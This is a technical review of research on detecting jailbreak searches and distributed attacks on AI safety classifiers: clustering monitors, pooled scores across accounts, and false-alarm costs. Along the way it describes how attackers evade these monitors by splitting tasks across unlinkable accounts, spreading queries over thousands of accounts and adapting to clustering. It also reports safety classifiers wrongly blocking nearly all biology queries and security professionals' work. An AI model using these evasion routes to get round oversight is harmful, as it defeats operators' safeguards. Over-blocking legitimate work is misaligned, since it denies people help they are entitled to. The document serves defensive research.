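where sₜ is the score at position t and s̄ is the average score. The upper sum runs over all pairs of scores k places apart. It is positive if such pairs tend to fall on the same side of the average, and negative if they tend to fall on opposite sides. Either pattern raises Q, because the formula squares ρₖ.

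If the scores are independent, Q roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with h degrees of freedom. That gives a p-value, the probability that independent scores would produce a Q at least as large as the one observed. Lee and colleagues flag a group when its p-value is below 0.025.

The two invented series below contain the same ten scores in different orders.

| Query | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
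|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Unplanned images | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 |

On a site that blocks at 0.9, neither series contains a near-threshold score. For the search, ρ₁ is 0.70 and ρ₂ is 0.41, so with two lags

Q = 10 × 12 × (0.49/9 + 0.17/8) = 9.1

With two lags, the p-value is e^(−Q/2), or 0.011, so the detector would flag the search if it accepted groups this short. For the unplanned images, ρ₁ is −0.25, ρ₂ is −0.16 and Q is 1.2. The p-value is 0.56, so there is no sign of a pattern.

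The number of lags affects how reliable the Ljung-Box test is on short series. MathWorks' *Ljung-Box Q-Test*, a software guide, recommends roughly the natural logarithm of the series length, which is two or three lags for 15 scores. In *Thoughts on the Ljung-Box test*, Hyndman (2014) simulated series of 20 independent values and found that the test gave too many false alarms with more than about five lags. Lee and colleagues do not report how many lags they used.

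### Results beside *Blacklight*

Lee and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.025 by comparing 15-query sequences from one score-based attack with sequences of unrelated images. It caught every attack and wrongly flagged 2% of the harmless sequences. A cut-off of 0.01 flagged no harmless sequences but caught only 52% of the attacks. An operator who can't tolerate a 2% false-alarm rate would probably have to wait for more than 15 queries.

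The main test covered five attacks: the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump, a version of HopSkipJump designed to evade *Blacklight*, and two score-based attacks. For each attack, Lee and colleagues took the first 50 queries against each of 20 images and hid them among 5,000 ordinary images and 2,000 camera stills. The table gives averages over the five attacks.

| Detector | True positive rate, CIFAR-10 | False positive rate, CIFAR-10 | True positive rate, ImageNet | False positive rate, ImageNet |
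|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 100% | 0% | 100% | 6% |
| *Blacklight*, recommended settings | 97% | 31% | 91% | 42% |
| *Blacklight*, tuned for accuracy | 67% | 0% | 54% | 0% |

Most of *Blacklight*'s false positives at its recommended settings came from the camera stills. The new detector did worst against the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, with a true positive rate of 98% and a false positive rate of 9%.

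It is unclear what these percentages measure. For this table, Lee and colleagues define both rates as shares of the flagged queries, so the two should add up to 100%. But *Blacklight*'s add up to 133% on ImageNet, and to 54% after tuning. The figures probably follow the usual definitions, which the paper gives earlier. If so, the new detector's 6% on ImageNet means about 420 false alarms among 7,000 harmless queries.

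A separate test avoids this problem by counting whole sequences of 50 queries. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the detector flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of the 300 harmless ones, which consisted of unrelated images, noisy copies of a single image, and successive camera stills. *Blacklight* also flagged every attack, but at its recommended settings it flagged at least 96 of the 100 camera sequences too. After tuning, it flagged no harmless sequences but caught 53 attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41 on ImageNet.

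The perfect score is slightly better than expected from this test. Independent scores produce a p-value below 0.025 about one time in 40, so 200 harmless sequences of similar images should set off about five alarms, and the chance of none is 0.6%. Perhaps the similarity phase never passed some of these sequences on. A running service may test a group again each time it grows, which gives a harmless group several chances to set off an alarm.

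### Is it earlier?

The detector identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. Since the two main decision-based attacks need at least 20,000 queries when there is no defence, an alarm at query 45 comes about 0.2% of the way through.

That is early enough to be useful, but checking for similarity alone can be faster. In its own tests, *Blacklight* detected four of the five attacks after an average of two to seven queries. Adding the order test reduces false alarms. The tests do not show whether it also works better than counting near-threshold scores, which could raise an alarm about as early against HopSkipJump.

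The experiments also included only the first 50 queries of a search, so they provide little evidence about the rest, and no average could have exceeded 50. The opening may be the easiest part to detect. The ten-query bisection of the two-feature filter has a p-value of 0.13 with two lags, which is too weak to flag. If 40 of HopSkipJump's tiny random tests follow, all scoring almost exactly 0.5, the p-value drops to about 0.0003 because the early scores vary much more than the later ones.

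If the record began after the bisection, it would contain only the tiny tests. HopSkipJump doesn't use the answer to one of these tests to choose the next, so their scores should look independent. The order test could therefore miss a search if the service had emptied its store partway through, or if a group had dropped its oldest queries, as groups in this detector do when full.

A large group of harmless images can cause a false alarm, because Q grows roughly in proportion to the number of scores for a given autocorrelation. With one lag and an autocorrelation of only 0.1, 50 scores give a p-value of 0.47, while 1,000 give 0.0015. Scores for frames from a car park camera could easily be that correlated as the light fades, with nobody searching. Limiting the group size reduces this problem but makes the detector more likely to lose the early scores from a search.

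The evidence on adaptive attacks is weak. Lee and colleagues tried Feng and colleagues' method against the similarity phase alone, on 20 images from each collection, and no attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. But Lee and colleagues' versions of the adaptive attacks also failed every time against *Blacklight* on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had reported 99% success. Either these versions were weaker than the originals or they had to meet a stricter standard. Lee and colleagues did not test an attacker who tries to disrupt the order of the scores, for example by sending altered copies with unrelated scores between the useful queries.

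### Honest rewording can drift too

People choose their next message based on the last answer, so the argument about camera frames does not apply to conversations. If a model refuses a request, the user may explain what the request is for or rephrase it.

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, simulated users of this kind. The simulated users made 398 requests that looked harmful but had a harmless purpose, then followed up on each first answer. A language model rated every answer for harmfulness from 1 to 5, and each conversation's score was its highest rating. When users clarified their purpose, the average score rose in all 14 models tested, by 0.6 to 2.4 points.

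Part of that rise comes from length, since a maximum can't fall as a conversation continues. But in conversations of the same lengths where users never clarified their purpose, the rating rose less in every model, by 0.2 to 1.8 points. Individual answers also scored 0.84 points above the model's average after a user repeated the request with its harmless purpose, compared with 0.32 after an explanation alone. An honest conversation can therefore produce rising scores, at least when the monitor scores the answers. The rise might be smaller for a monitor that scores only the requests.

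*TRACE* (2026) includes this pattern in a detector's training data. It takes sensitive but harmless requests and precedes each with as many as three exchanges that gradually lead up to it. Such conversations may be a small share of ordinary traffic. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) reports that about 2.5% of responses were refusals in one public collection of chat logs and fewer than 1% in another. But a service that gives a million answers a day would still produce 10,000 refusals at a rate of 1%, and any of them might lead an honest user to try again.

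Scores may not drift upwards during an attack. In *ADVERSA* (2026), scores in unsuccessful attacks on language models varied at first and then settled on refusal, with no steady rise.

Conversations are also too short for the Ljung–Box test. Even a perfectly steady rise over four messages gives a p-value of 0.48 with one lag. A service would have to combine several conversations to get 15 scores, or look for another kind of pattern.

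### The length of the conversation

In *PSYCHOPASS*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) tested whether the path a conversation takes can predict if an attack will succeed. They ran 7,525 automated attacks of one published type against four language models, with a limit of eight turns, and 69.6% succeeded. They converted each message into a list of numbers, treated the lists as points along a path, and trained simple classifiers on features such as the path's length and directness.

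The AUROC was 0.991, which is the probability that the classifier rates a randomly chosen successful attack above a randomly chosen failed one. Chance would give 0.5. Almost all of that performance came from conversation length. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after an average of 3.3 turns, while every failed attack ran for the full eight. Removing the number of turns from the features made no difference, because it could still be inferred from the length of the path. A live monitor could not use this information, since the final length of a conversation is not available at turn two.

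Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations that reached six turns and cut them all to the first six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. Their analysis converts these figures into distances between the two groups of attacks:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and d is the distance between the groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to a d of 3.35, and 0.70 to a d of 0.74. If length and shape contribute independently, their squared distances add, so shape accounts for about 5% of the total (0.74² / 3.35²) and length for the other 95%.

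Some of the remaining signal appears in the first two turns. Using only those turns, the better classifier had an AUROC of 0.61, and 31% of the attacks it flagged went on to succeed, compared with 22% of all attacks in the sample. Llama Guard, a classifier that judges content, performed at chance on the same turns. The early signal might help decide which conversations to examine more closely, but it is too weak to justify blocking anyone.

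Even this result leaves out most successful attacks. The percentages in the paper imply about 5,240 successes overall, but the early warning was tested on only the slowest eighth, about 640, because the rest had finished too soon to be in the six-turn sample.

The study also contains no harmless conversations. It separates successful attacks from failed ones, whereas an operator needs to separate attackers from everyone else. Other datasets mix these two tasks, since some label every attempted attack as positive and others label only the successful ones (*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations*, 2026). *Conf-Guard* (2026) sets the target stopping point at the last turn where the conversation is still acceptable, because stopping sooner is needlessly strict and stopping later is unsafe.

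Adding harmless conversations helps only if they resemble real ones. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (Sheta, Deuja and colleagues, 2026) tested a detector based on a language model's internal gradients. The detector separated 537 human-written attacks from 183 machine-written harmless chats with an AUROC of 0.98. The harmless chats were mostly two turns long and covered subjects such as cooking and travel. When the attacks were compared with 2,000 real chats of matched length, the AUROC was 0.76. The cut-off that had wrongly flagged 9% of the machine-written chats flagged 91% of the real ones.

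The same detector did even worse on successful attacks of the type Ozmen and Majumdar used. When it scored the user's messages three at a time, the AUROC was 0.31, which means these attackers' messages usually scored as less harmful than ordinary people's.

Detectors that add up risk over a conversation can also be sensitive to how their designers set the cut-off. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) set each detector to catch 90% of the attacks in a benchmark and then ran it on about 1,000 public chats. One detector wrongly flagged 11.6% of them, and 20% when the cut-off came from a reworded version of the benchmark. Two others flagged none. A filter had already removed chats with known unsafe keywords, so the test probably included few of the honest but sensitive conversations that are hardest to tell from an attack.

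## Do these warnings work for language models with many accounts?

One conversation gives a monitor only a few scores, and an attacker can open another conversation or account before the scores form a pattern. The operator of a language model, like the photo site, therefore has to find which queries are part of the same attack. Monitors that compare images did this fairly well until attackers adapted to them. Text makes it harder in three ways.

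Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* that a monitor for text has to judge similarity by meaning, which is harder than measuring the pixel distance between two images. An attacker can make the same request twice without repeating a word, whereas an altered photograph has to keep looking like the original.

Honest users also send similar requests. They send image classifiers camera stills and reposted pictures, which Sabolić and colleagues overlook when they write that only attackers sent many similar queries. The overlap between honest users and attackers is much greater with text. Hundreds of students may ask for help with the same exercise on the evening before a deadline, so a group of similar requests is weak evidence of an attack unless something else about it looks suspicious.

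One attacker may also hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes three AI companies that exchanged over 16 million messages with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models on the answers. A single reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed their traffic with requests from unrelated customers. These campaigns copied a model rather than searching for gaps in a filter, but they show how many accounts a determined attacker can get.

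*Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, an announcement published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in February 2026, reports that an automated search got past leading safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI using only block-or-allow answers. The search took about 660,000 queries against Anthropic's safeguards and 800,000 against OpenAI's, and drew many flags. Spread over 24,000 accounts, 660,000 queries would come to fewer than 28 each. The institute's test accounts were exempt from bans. In the accompanying paper, *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues (2026) expect that repeated flags would get an ordinary account banned. They recommend monitoring that looks for patterns across many interactions.

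The flags alone might be enough to detect a search that draws so many, if the operator could link them. Sub-threshold scores would be more useful against an attacker who avoids flags, as the stealthy attacks on image classifiers did.

### Adding up scores from different accounts

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test of pooled sub-threshold scores. The researchers wanted to catch attackers who split a harmful computing task into ordinary-looking pieces and send each piece from a different account. They cite a campaign against thirty targets that Anthropic uncovered only by piecing together evidence from separate sessions. Unlike in an adversarial search, these attackers don't have to get each piece past a filter by trial and error, but a monitor for either problem has to collect weak evidence from accounts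 that seem unconnected.

Their monitor handles each new request in five steps:

1. A language model judges the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a score from 0 to 1. If the score is high enough, the service can refuse at once.
2. A second program, an embedding model, turns the same text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
3. The monitor compares this list with the average list of each existing cluster, or group of similar requests, drawn from all accounts. The request joins the nearest cluster if it is close enough, and otherwise starts a new one.
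4. The cluster stores the request and its score, leaving out exact duplicates.
5. The monitor adds up the highest scores in the cluster. If the sum passes a limit, and enough earlier requests scored above a set minimum, another language model reads the most suspicious requests together and decides whether to allow the new one.

A request can also go to the second model because its own score is high, but not high enough for a refusal. This part of the design applies a near-threshold margin to single requests.

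Comparing each request with cluster averages saves a lot of computation. If a million earlier requests formed 5,000 clusters, the monitor would make 5,000 comparisons instead of a million. The second model is slower, but it runs so rarely that about 99% of requests take hardly any longer than with an ordinary monitor.

Suppose a service refuses any request that scores 0.9 or more. It sends a cluster for review when the five highest scores add up to at least 3.5 and at least five earlier requests scored 0.5 or more. Seven accounts send one request each, and all seven requests are in the same cluster.

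| Request | Account | Score | Sum of the cluster's five highest scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | H | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| 2 | J | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| 3 | K | 0.71 | 1.68 |
| 4 | L | 0.66 | 2.34 |
| 5 | M | 0.58 | 2.92 |
| 6 | N | 0.74 | 3.31 |
| 7 | P | 0.79 | 3.52 |

The seventh request triggers a review, although no request scored above 0.79 and no account sent more than one. A margin from 0.85 to 0.95, like the photo site's, would have caught none of these requests. The limit of 3.5 amounts to an average of 0.7 over five requests, so this kind of monitor detects groups of moderately suspicious requests, whether or not their scores are close to the threshold. Evidence that it works therefore doesn't show that scores just under the threshold are especially informative.

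The monitor adds up only the few highest scores in a cluster, because adding up every score would give popular but harmless subjects a high total. If a hundred students each asked a homework question that scored 0.05, the total would be 5, but the five highest scores would add up to only 0.25.

Large clusters remain a problem because a few of their harmless requests will score high by chance. Suppose 1% of harmless requests on some subject score 0.7 or more. A cluster of 100 such requests has about a 0.3% chance of containing at least five that score this high, but a cluster of 1,000 has a 97% chance. On a busy service, the sum would flag almost every large cluster on a sensitive subject for review, and the number of false alarms would depend on the second model's judgement.

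### How much pooling helped

Brown and colleagues tested the monitor on 50 attacks built from cybersecurity exercises. They hid each attack among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, taken from records of coding assistants and web chats, and repeated the test five times with new harmless traffic. For comparison, they used the same language model to judge each conversation separately.

An attack counts as caught if the monitor refuses any of its harmful requests. The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations in which the monitor refuses at least one request.

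| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Separate conversations | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Pooled across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Separate conversations | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Pooled across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Separate conversations | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 times | Pooled across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |

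At similar false positive rates, pooling caught roughly 10 percentage points more attacks. With a fixed target of catching 85% of attacks, it halved the false positive rate. The pooled monitor performed worse with more harmless traffic. When it caught about 85% of attacks, its false positive rate was around 3% in the smaller test and 4.3% in the larger one. Even the larger test, which in one example had 27,200 harmless conversations and 272 harmful ones, is small compared with a real service, and the paper reports that pooling's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows.

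The pooled monitor was also faster. Time to detection is the number of turns the attacker takes before the monitor flags a harmful one. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, the paper's measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 turns to 25.4. This measure counts a missed attack at its full length. The slower monitor caught 68.3% of attacks and the faster one 85.0%, so part of the improvement comes from missing fewer attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

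Counting an attack as caught after one refusal is generous, because the attacker can continue from the other accounts. The comparison also tests the whole system at once, so the gain could come from the summed scores, the clustering, or letting a language model read several related requests together. An operator who copied only the summed scores might gain much less.

### Repeated jailbreak attempts

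In the exercise most relevant to adversarial search, six people attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They could see its scores and clusters, open new sessions and switch user IDs. They made more than 100,000 attacks across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs.

Brown and colleagues designed the monitor for split tasks, but it also helped catch ordinary jailbreaks. People trying to get a request through submitted variants of it in new sessions and under new IDs, and the second model could read those variants side by side. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. Activity within a single conversation helped less. The flagging rate rose over roughly the first 8,000 tokens and then levelled off.

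This is consistent with the idea that repetition makes a search detectable, even when the attacker keeps changing accounts. A controlled comparison would be stronger evidence, because attempts late in a two-month exercise may differ from early ones in other ways. For instance, the late attempts might be more obvious, which would make them easier to flag regardless of what came before.

The exercise also exposed two faults. Requests from one attack could be spread across several neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review. Ambiguous requests could stay in a cluster's memory too long, which caused false alarms. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that it considers several related clusters at a time and passes on only the highest-scoring requests. They write that an attacker who puts enough effort into disguise can still complete part of a task.

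### Stopping automated searches

Sabolić and colleagues tested whether a monitor of this kind can stop an automated search. They adapted the design of Brown and colleagues, but their version sends a cluster for review as soon as it holds five requests, regardless of their scores. The reviewing model reads a sample of the requests, starting with any that the first classifier blocked. If it judges the cluster harmful, the service refuses every later request assigned to that cluster. The monitor has no information about accounts and relies only on what the requests mean.

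They ran two published search programs against 35 harmful requests, chosen because they were hard for one of the programs. A search succeeded if the service let through a query that contained the original request word for word. They did not check whether a language model would have given a useful answer.

| | First classifier alone | With the clustering monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Success of the search developed at UK AISI | 77% | 0% |
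| Success of an older search, known as PAIR | 80% | 9% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 0.35% | 3.5% |

These percentages mean that, out of 35 requests, the first search went from 27 successes to none and the second from 28 to 3. The first search could send up to 250,000 queries per request, but the monitor always blocked its clusters within a few queries. After that, every answer was a refusal, which gave the search no information for improving its queries.

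The monitor also blocked ten times as many harmless requests. Sabolić and colleagues measured this separately, by filling the monitor's memory with 20,000 harmless requests and then mixing attack queries into more harmless traffic. The success rates in the table come from runs with no harmless traffic. Clusters in those runs held only attack queries, which probably made them easier for the reviewing model to recognise. On a real service, the same clusters might also contain many harmless requests.

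Attacks adapted to the monitor brought the success rate back up to as much as 100%. Attackers could also make the monitor block more harmless requests.

Sabolić and colleagues set out three goals that a clustering monitor has to meet:

1. It has to gather the queries from one attack into the same cluster.
2. The reviewing model has to recognise that cluster as an attack.
3. The monitor must not block too many harmless requests.

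Looser clusters capture more of an attack, but they also include more honest users. Those users' requests make the attack harder to recognise, and they are refused too if the service blocks the whole cluster. A chemistry teacher whose question landed in a blocked cluster would be refused because of what strangers had asked earlier. The monitor of Brown and colleagues is less harmful to honest users because it makes a new decision about each request it reviews, but it has to call the second model more often once a cluster looks suspicious.

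Sub-threshold scores could help with the third goal, just as they could separate car park stills from a search. A rule based only on group size sends every group of five similar requests for review, and each mistake by the second model blocks a subject for everyone. A rule based on summed scores would not send low-scoring groups for review. The two papers used different attacks and different traffic, so their false positive rates don't show which rule is better.

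The results also come from general-purpose language models that follow written instructions. Sabolić and colleagues note that classifiers trained for the task might do better, and that monitors which link queries by something other than meaning may not share these weaknesses.

### Linking accounts by other signs

Anthropic used more than the meaning of the requests to trace the copying campaigns. In one campaign, accounts shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic with identical patterns. Anthropic also compared internet addresses and the technical details attached to each request.

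Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Agent Campaign Attribution*, tested how well such traces can link sessions when the attacker's identity is hidden. They studied AI agents, language models that carry out tasks with software tools, in an organisation where all requests pass through one gateway. For each pair of sessions, their method calculates

K = 0.6 × (similarity of tool use) + 0.4 × (similarity of writing style)

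Tool use covers which tools the agent called, in what order, and what it tried after a failure. Writing style covers short runs of characters, which reflect habits of punctuation and phrasing. The researchers also measured timing but gave it a weight of zero because it did not help in their calibration data.

The method had an AUROC of 0.82 for telling pairs of sessions from the same campaign apart from unrelated pairs. Methods that used only the scores from ordinary detectors performed close to chance, because unrelated sessions, like unrelated images, can have the same score.

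An AUROC of 0.82 is also too low for grouping sessions automatically, because so few pairs of sessions belong to the same campaign. Among 1,000 sessions, a campaign of ten accounts for only 45 of the 499,500 pairs. An investigator could still use the ranking to decide where to look first. Park and colleagues left out attackers who can test their queries against the detector and adjust them, so the figure may not hold against a capable opponent.

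### Identities that nobody can link

In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (August 2026), Sun, Zhao and colleagues asked what a monitor can do when an attacker's accounts leave no such traces. Like Brown and colleagues, they studied harmful tasks split into pieces that a service would normally allow. Honest users ask for the same pieces, and the attacker combines the answers somewhere the service cannot monitor.

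Suppose that a task needs one particular piece of code and that 20 honest programmers ask for the same piece. The service receives 21 requests and has no way to tell which one is the attacker's. To stop the attack half the time, it has to refuse each request half the time, and so refuses ten honest programmers on average. Sun and colleagues proved a general version of this trade-off. If the attacker makes one attempt, the lowest success rate that any monitor can achieve is

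1 − B / D

where B is the average number of honest requests it refuses and D is the number it would have to refuse to stop every attack. In the example, D is 20 and B is 10, which gives 50%.

Retries make the trade-off worse, as they did with noisy filters. An attacker who gets through half the time has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts.

The monitor does better if honest users keep the same recognisable accounts while the attacker uses new ones, since it can then be stricter with newcomers. In one such case, Sun and colleagues calculated that an ideal monitor could stop all attacks limited to one attempt by refusing 0.8% of honest requests. When honest users also arrived through new accounts, it had to refuse 17.5%. Even in the first case, with refusals limited to 1%, the attacker succeeded 37% of the time with two attempts and 92% with sixteen.

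They then tested ten policies, ranging from no defence to a monitor that was told exactly which piece each request would provide. The test used 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces. A policy could refuse at most 1% of those honest requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Every policy either exceeded a limit or failed to stop the attacks. On kinds of task new to the defences, attacks on the policies that stayed within both limits succeeded at least 99% of the time with one attempt and every time with two.

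One of the ten policies was modelled on the monitor of Brown and colleagues. Its scores were very good at telling requests for the relevant pieces from unrelated traffic, with an AUROC of 0.97. But once the researchers had removed a stock phrase that gave away the honest requests, the scores were no better than chance at telling the attacker's requests from honest requests for the same pieces (AUROC 0.50). Within the limits, the policy refused nothing and stopped no attacks.

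The missing information was the link between accounts, so a better classifier would not have solved the problem. A hypothetical monitor that knew who was combining the answers stopped every attack without refusing any honest request. Sun and colleagues suggest linking identities reliably, imposing a cost on new identities or retries, and controlling how people can use the answers.

An adversarial search is easier to spot than a split task because its queries are usually disguised versions of something prohibited. Few honest users send long runs of such requests, although security professionals and people rephrasing after a mistaken refusal send some. This difference probably explains why the monitor of Sabolić and colleagues could stop the unmodified searches without account information. In both cases, though, retries matter if new accounts are free.

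### What scores look like in practice

No operator seems to have published the distribution of near-threshold scores from a deployed language-model classifier under attack. With that distribution, we could compare the share of queries from a real adversarial search that falls in each band below the threshold with the share of ordinary traffic that does.

The nearest published figures describe ordinary traffic. Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real traffic for a month from December 2025. A fast first classifier passed about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, and the combined system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal, or about one in 110 of those passed on. Harmless use can therefore crowd the range between the threshold for a second check and the threshold for refusal. But the two thresholds apply to different scores, since the final score combines the results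 of both classifiers, and the percentages don't show how many queries fell just short of either threshold.

People paid to look for weaknesses also made about 198,000 attempts against that system, and the paper reports that they found one serious weakness. The system must have scored those attempts, so Anthropic could probably calculate how many came close to the threshold.

Laboratory evidence is partial. Davies and colleagues tracked the hidden score of a simple classifier during their search, but they built that classifier themselves by prompting a small language model. Their plot shows the score of the final harmful request, not the scores of all the queries an operator would see.

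*Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks* (2026) examines attacks that hide instructions in text to mislead a classifier, and treats low classifier confidence as an alarm. The defender collects harmless examples and sets the alarm level so that, on average, no more than 5% of new harmless inputs trigger it. With 199 harmless examples ranked from highest to lowest confidence, the alarm goes off for any input with lower confidence than the 190th. The method needs no examples of attacks, but it checks each input separately and would miss an attack that leaves the classifier confident in the wrong label.

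To find out how many attack queries score within a given margin of the blocking threshold, an operator would have to run known attacks against its own classifier and log the scores.

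## What does a warning cost in false alarms, and what can be done on one?

Because attackers are rare, most alarms will be false even if a monitor catches almost every search. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to attackers, and its monitor flags 95% of the attackers' accounts and 0.1% of the others. That makes 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so about 9% of the alarms are correct. If only ten accounts belonged to attackers, about 1% would be correct.

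False alarms also build up over time. If the monitor re-evaluates every account each month and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 12,000 accounts at least once in a year.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 50 false ones remain, so 63% of the remaining alarms are true. However, the service lets go nine or ten attackers whom the first check caught. At ten minutes per alarm, review time would fall from about 180 hours to 23.

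The same calculation is easier to extend when written as odds:

odds that an alarm is right = (attackers / innocent accounts) × (share of attackers flagged / share of innocent accounts flagged)

After the first check, the odds that an alarm is true are 100/999,900 × 0.95/0.001, or about 0.095, which is one true alarm for every 10.5 false ones. The second check multiplies these odds by 0.90/0.05, or 18, giving 1.7 true alarms for every false one.

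Multiplying like this is valid only if the two checks make independent mistakes. If the harmless uploads that triggered the first check also tend to trigger the second, the second check might confirm half of the false alarms instead of 5%. Only 15% of the confirmed alarms would then be correct.

A second check of a different kind is therefore more useful than another of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues compared how several classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. One was a probe, a small classifier that reads the internal activity of the language model it protects. Two separate classifiers ranked the attempts more similarly than the probe and a separate classifier did, and combining the probe with a separate classifier stopped the most attacks. The comparison used only attacks, so it is better evidence about missed attacks than about false alarms.

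### Honest users near the threshold

A false positive rate of 0.1% is an average, so most of the false alarms can fall on a few people. Suppose 10,000 of the million accounts belong to security staff, and the monitor wrongly flags 5% of them but only 0.05% of other honest users. The overall rate is still about 0.1%, but security staff, who make up 1% of the users, get about half of the false alarms.

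Published tests have found gaps of this kind. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested classifiers that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The table shows how often two of the classifiers flagged harmless inputs.

| Harmless input | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, as classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
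| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Single questions about security | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Longer conversations about security | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The security questions included requests to explain a famous data breach or to review code for weaknesses. The probe wrongly flagged them about ten times as often as ordinary coding requests, and the language model did so nearly fifty times as often. Google's researchers accept some of these false alarms. Their overall measure of error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic 25 times as much as one on a harmless security question.

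Anthropic intends the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026, to block penetration testing, in which an organisation hires people to break into its own systems. Anthropic's account of these safeguards explains that the legitimacy of such work depends on who is doing it and who gave permission, and the text of a request cannot prove either.

Anthropic also blocks a large share of lower-risk requests, such as scans of publicly accessible systems. It calls this a safety margin, meaning that it refuses requests that are probably harmless in case a few are not. These requests score on the blocked side of the threshold, outside the band just below it that a monitor watches. If the safety margin is wide, honest professionals will accumulate flags as well as near misses, and a monitor that counts either will raise false alarms about them.

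Biologists have had even more trouble. Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that its classifiers blocked almost every biology query when the model launched. Useful and dangerous research can look alike. For example, scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article on independent tests of the model, reports that Fable 5's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. It argues that Anthropic's safety measures have made it impossible to measure the model's abilities directly.

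Other false alarms are harder to foresee. *Clio* (2024) describes a tool that Anthropic uses to group conversations by topic. The company's researchers used it to check their safety classifiers and found that they wrongly flagged advice on CVs, programming questions about networks, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers may have flagged the CVs because they contain so much personal information.

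In the same study, the classifiers flagged 60% of conversations in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. *Clio* treats the unflagged conversations as probable misses. But similar requests fell on both sides of the threshold, so many of them probably scored close to it, and a novelist's requests for help with a milder book could easily score just below it.

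Content moderators may be the worst affected by false alarms, because their job involves pasting in the material a filter is meant to catch. No company seems to publish a false positive rate for them, or for people rewording a refused request.

### Sending middling scores to a second classifier

Some services already treat a middling score as a reason to look again, but only within a single exchange, by passing the case from a cheap first check to a costlier second one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, write the cost as

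total cost = cost of first check + f × cost of second check

where f is the share of harmless inputs that the first check passes on. The formula leaves out harmful inputs because they make up a negligible share of real traffic. In the paper's illustrative figures, a probe costs 0.1% as much as running the language model itself, and a large separate classifier costs 25%. If the probe passes on 5.5% of inputs, as it did in Anthropic's later test on real traffic, the total is 0.1% + 5.5% × 25%, or about 1.5%. That is a seventeenth of the cost of running the large classifier on everything.

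A false alarm from the first check uses only a little computing, because the second check makes the decision, so the operator can set the first threshold low. Cunningham and colleagues compared four versions of Anthropic's filters. Paid testers then attacked the filters to find weaknesses.

| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per 100,000 attempts | Real queries refused |
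|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on the request and the answer | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the request | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two such classifiers, cheap then costly | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| A probe, then a costly classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the second. Its final score gives the probe a weight of 0.55 and the more compute-intensive classifier 0.45, so the probe's score still counts after it passes a case on. The attackers found 13, 2, 5 and 1 serious weaknesses in the four systems, and the last three counts are so small that the differences among them could be due to chance.

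Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The 0.38% was an increase in refusals on a sample of 5,000 conversations. The 0.073% in the first row is probably a fairer comparison. The final system refused slightly more than the two before it.

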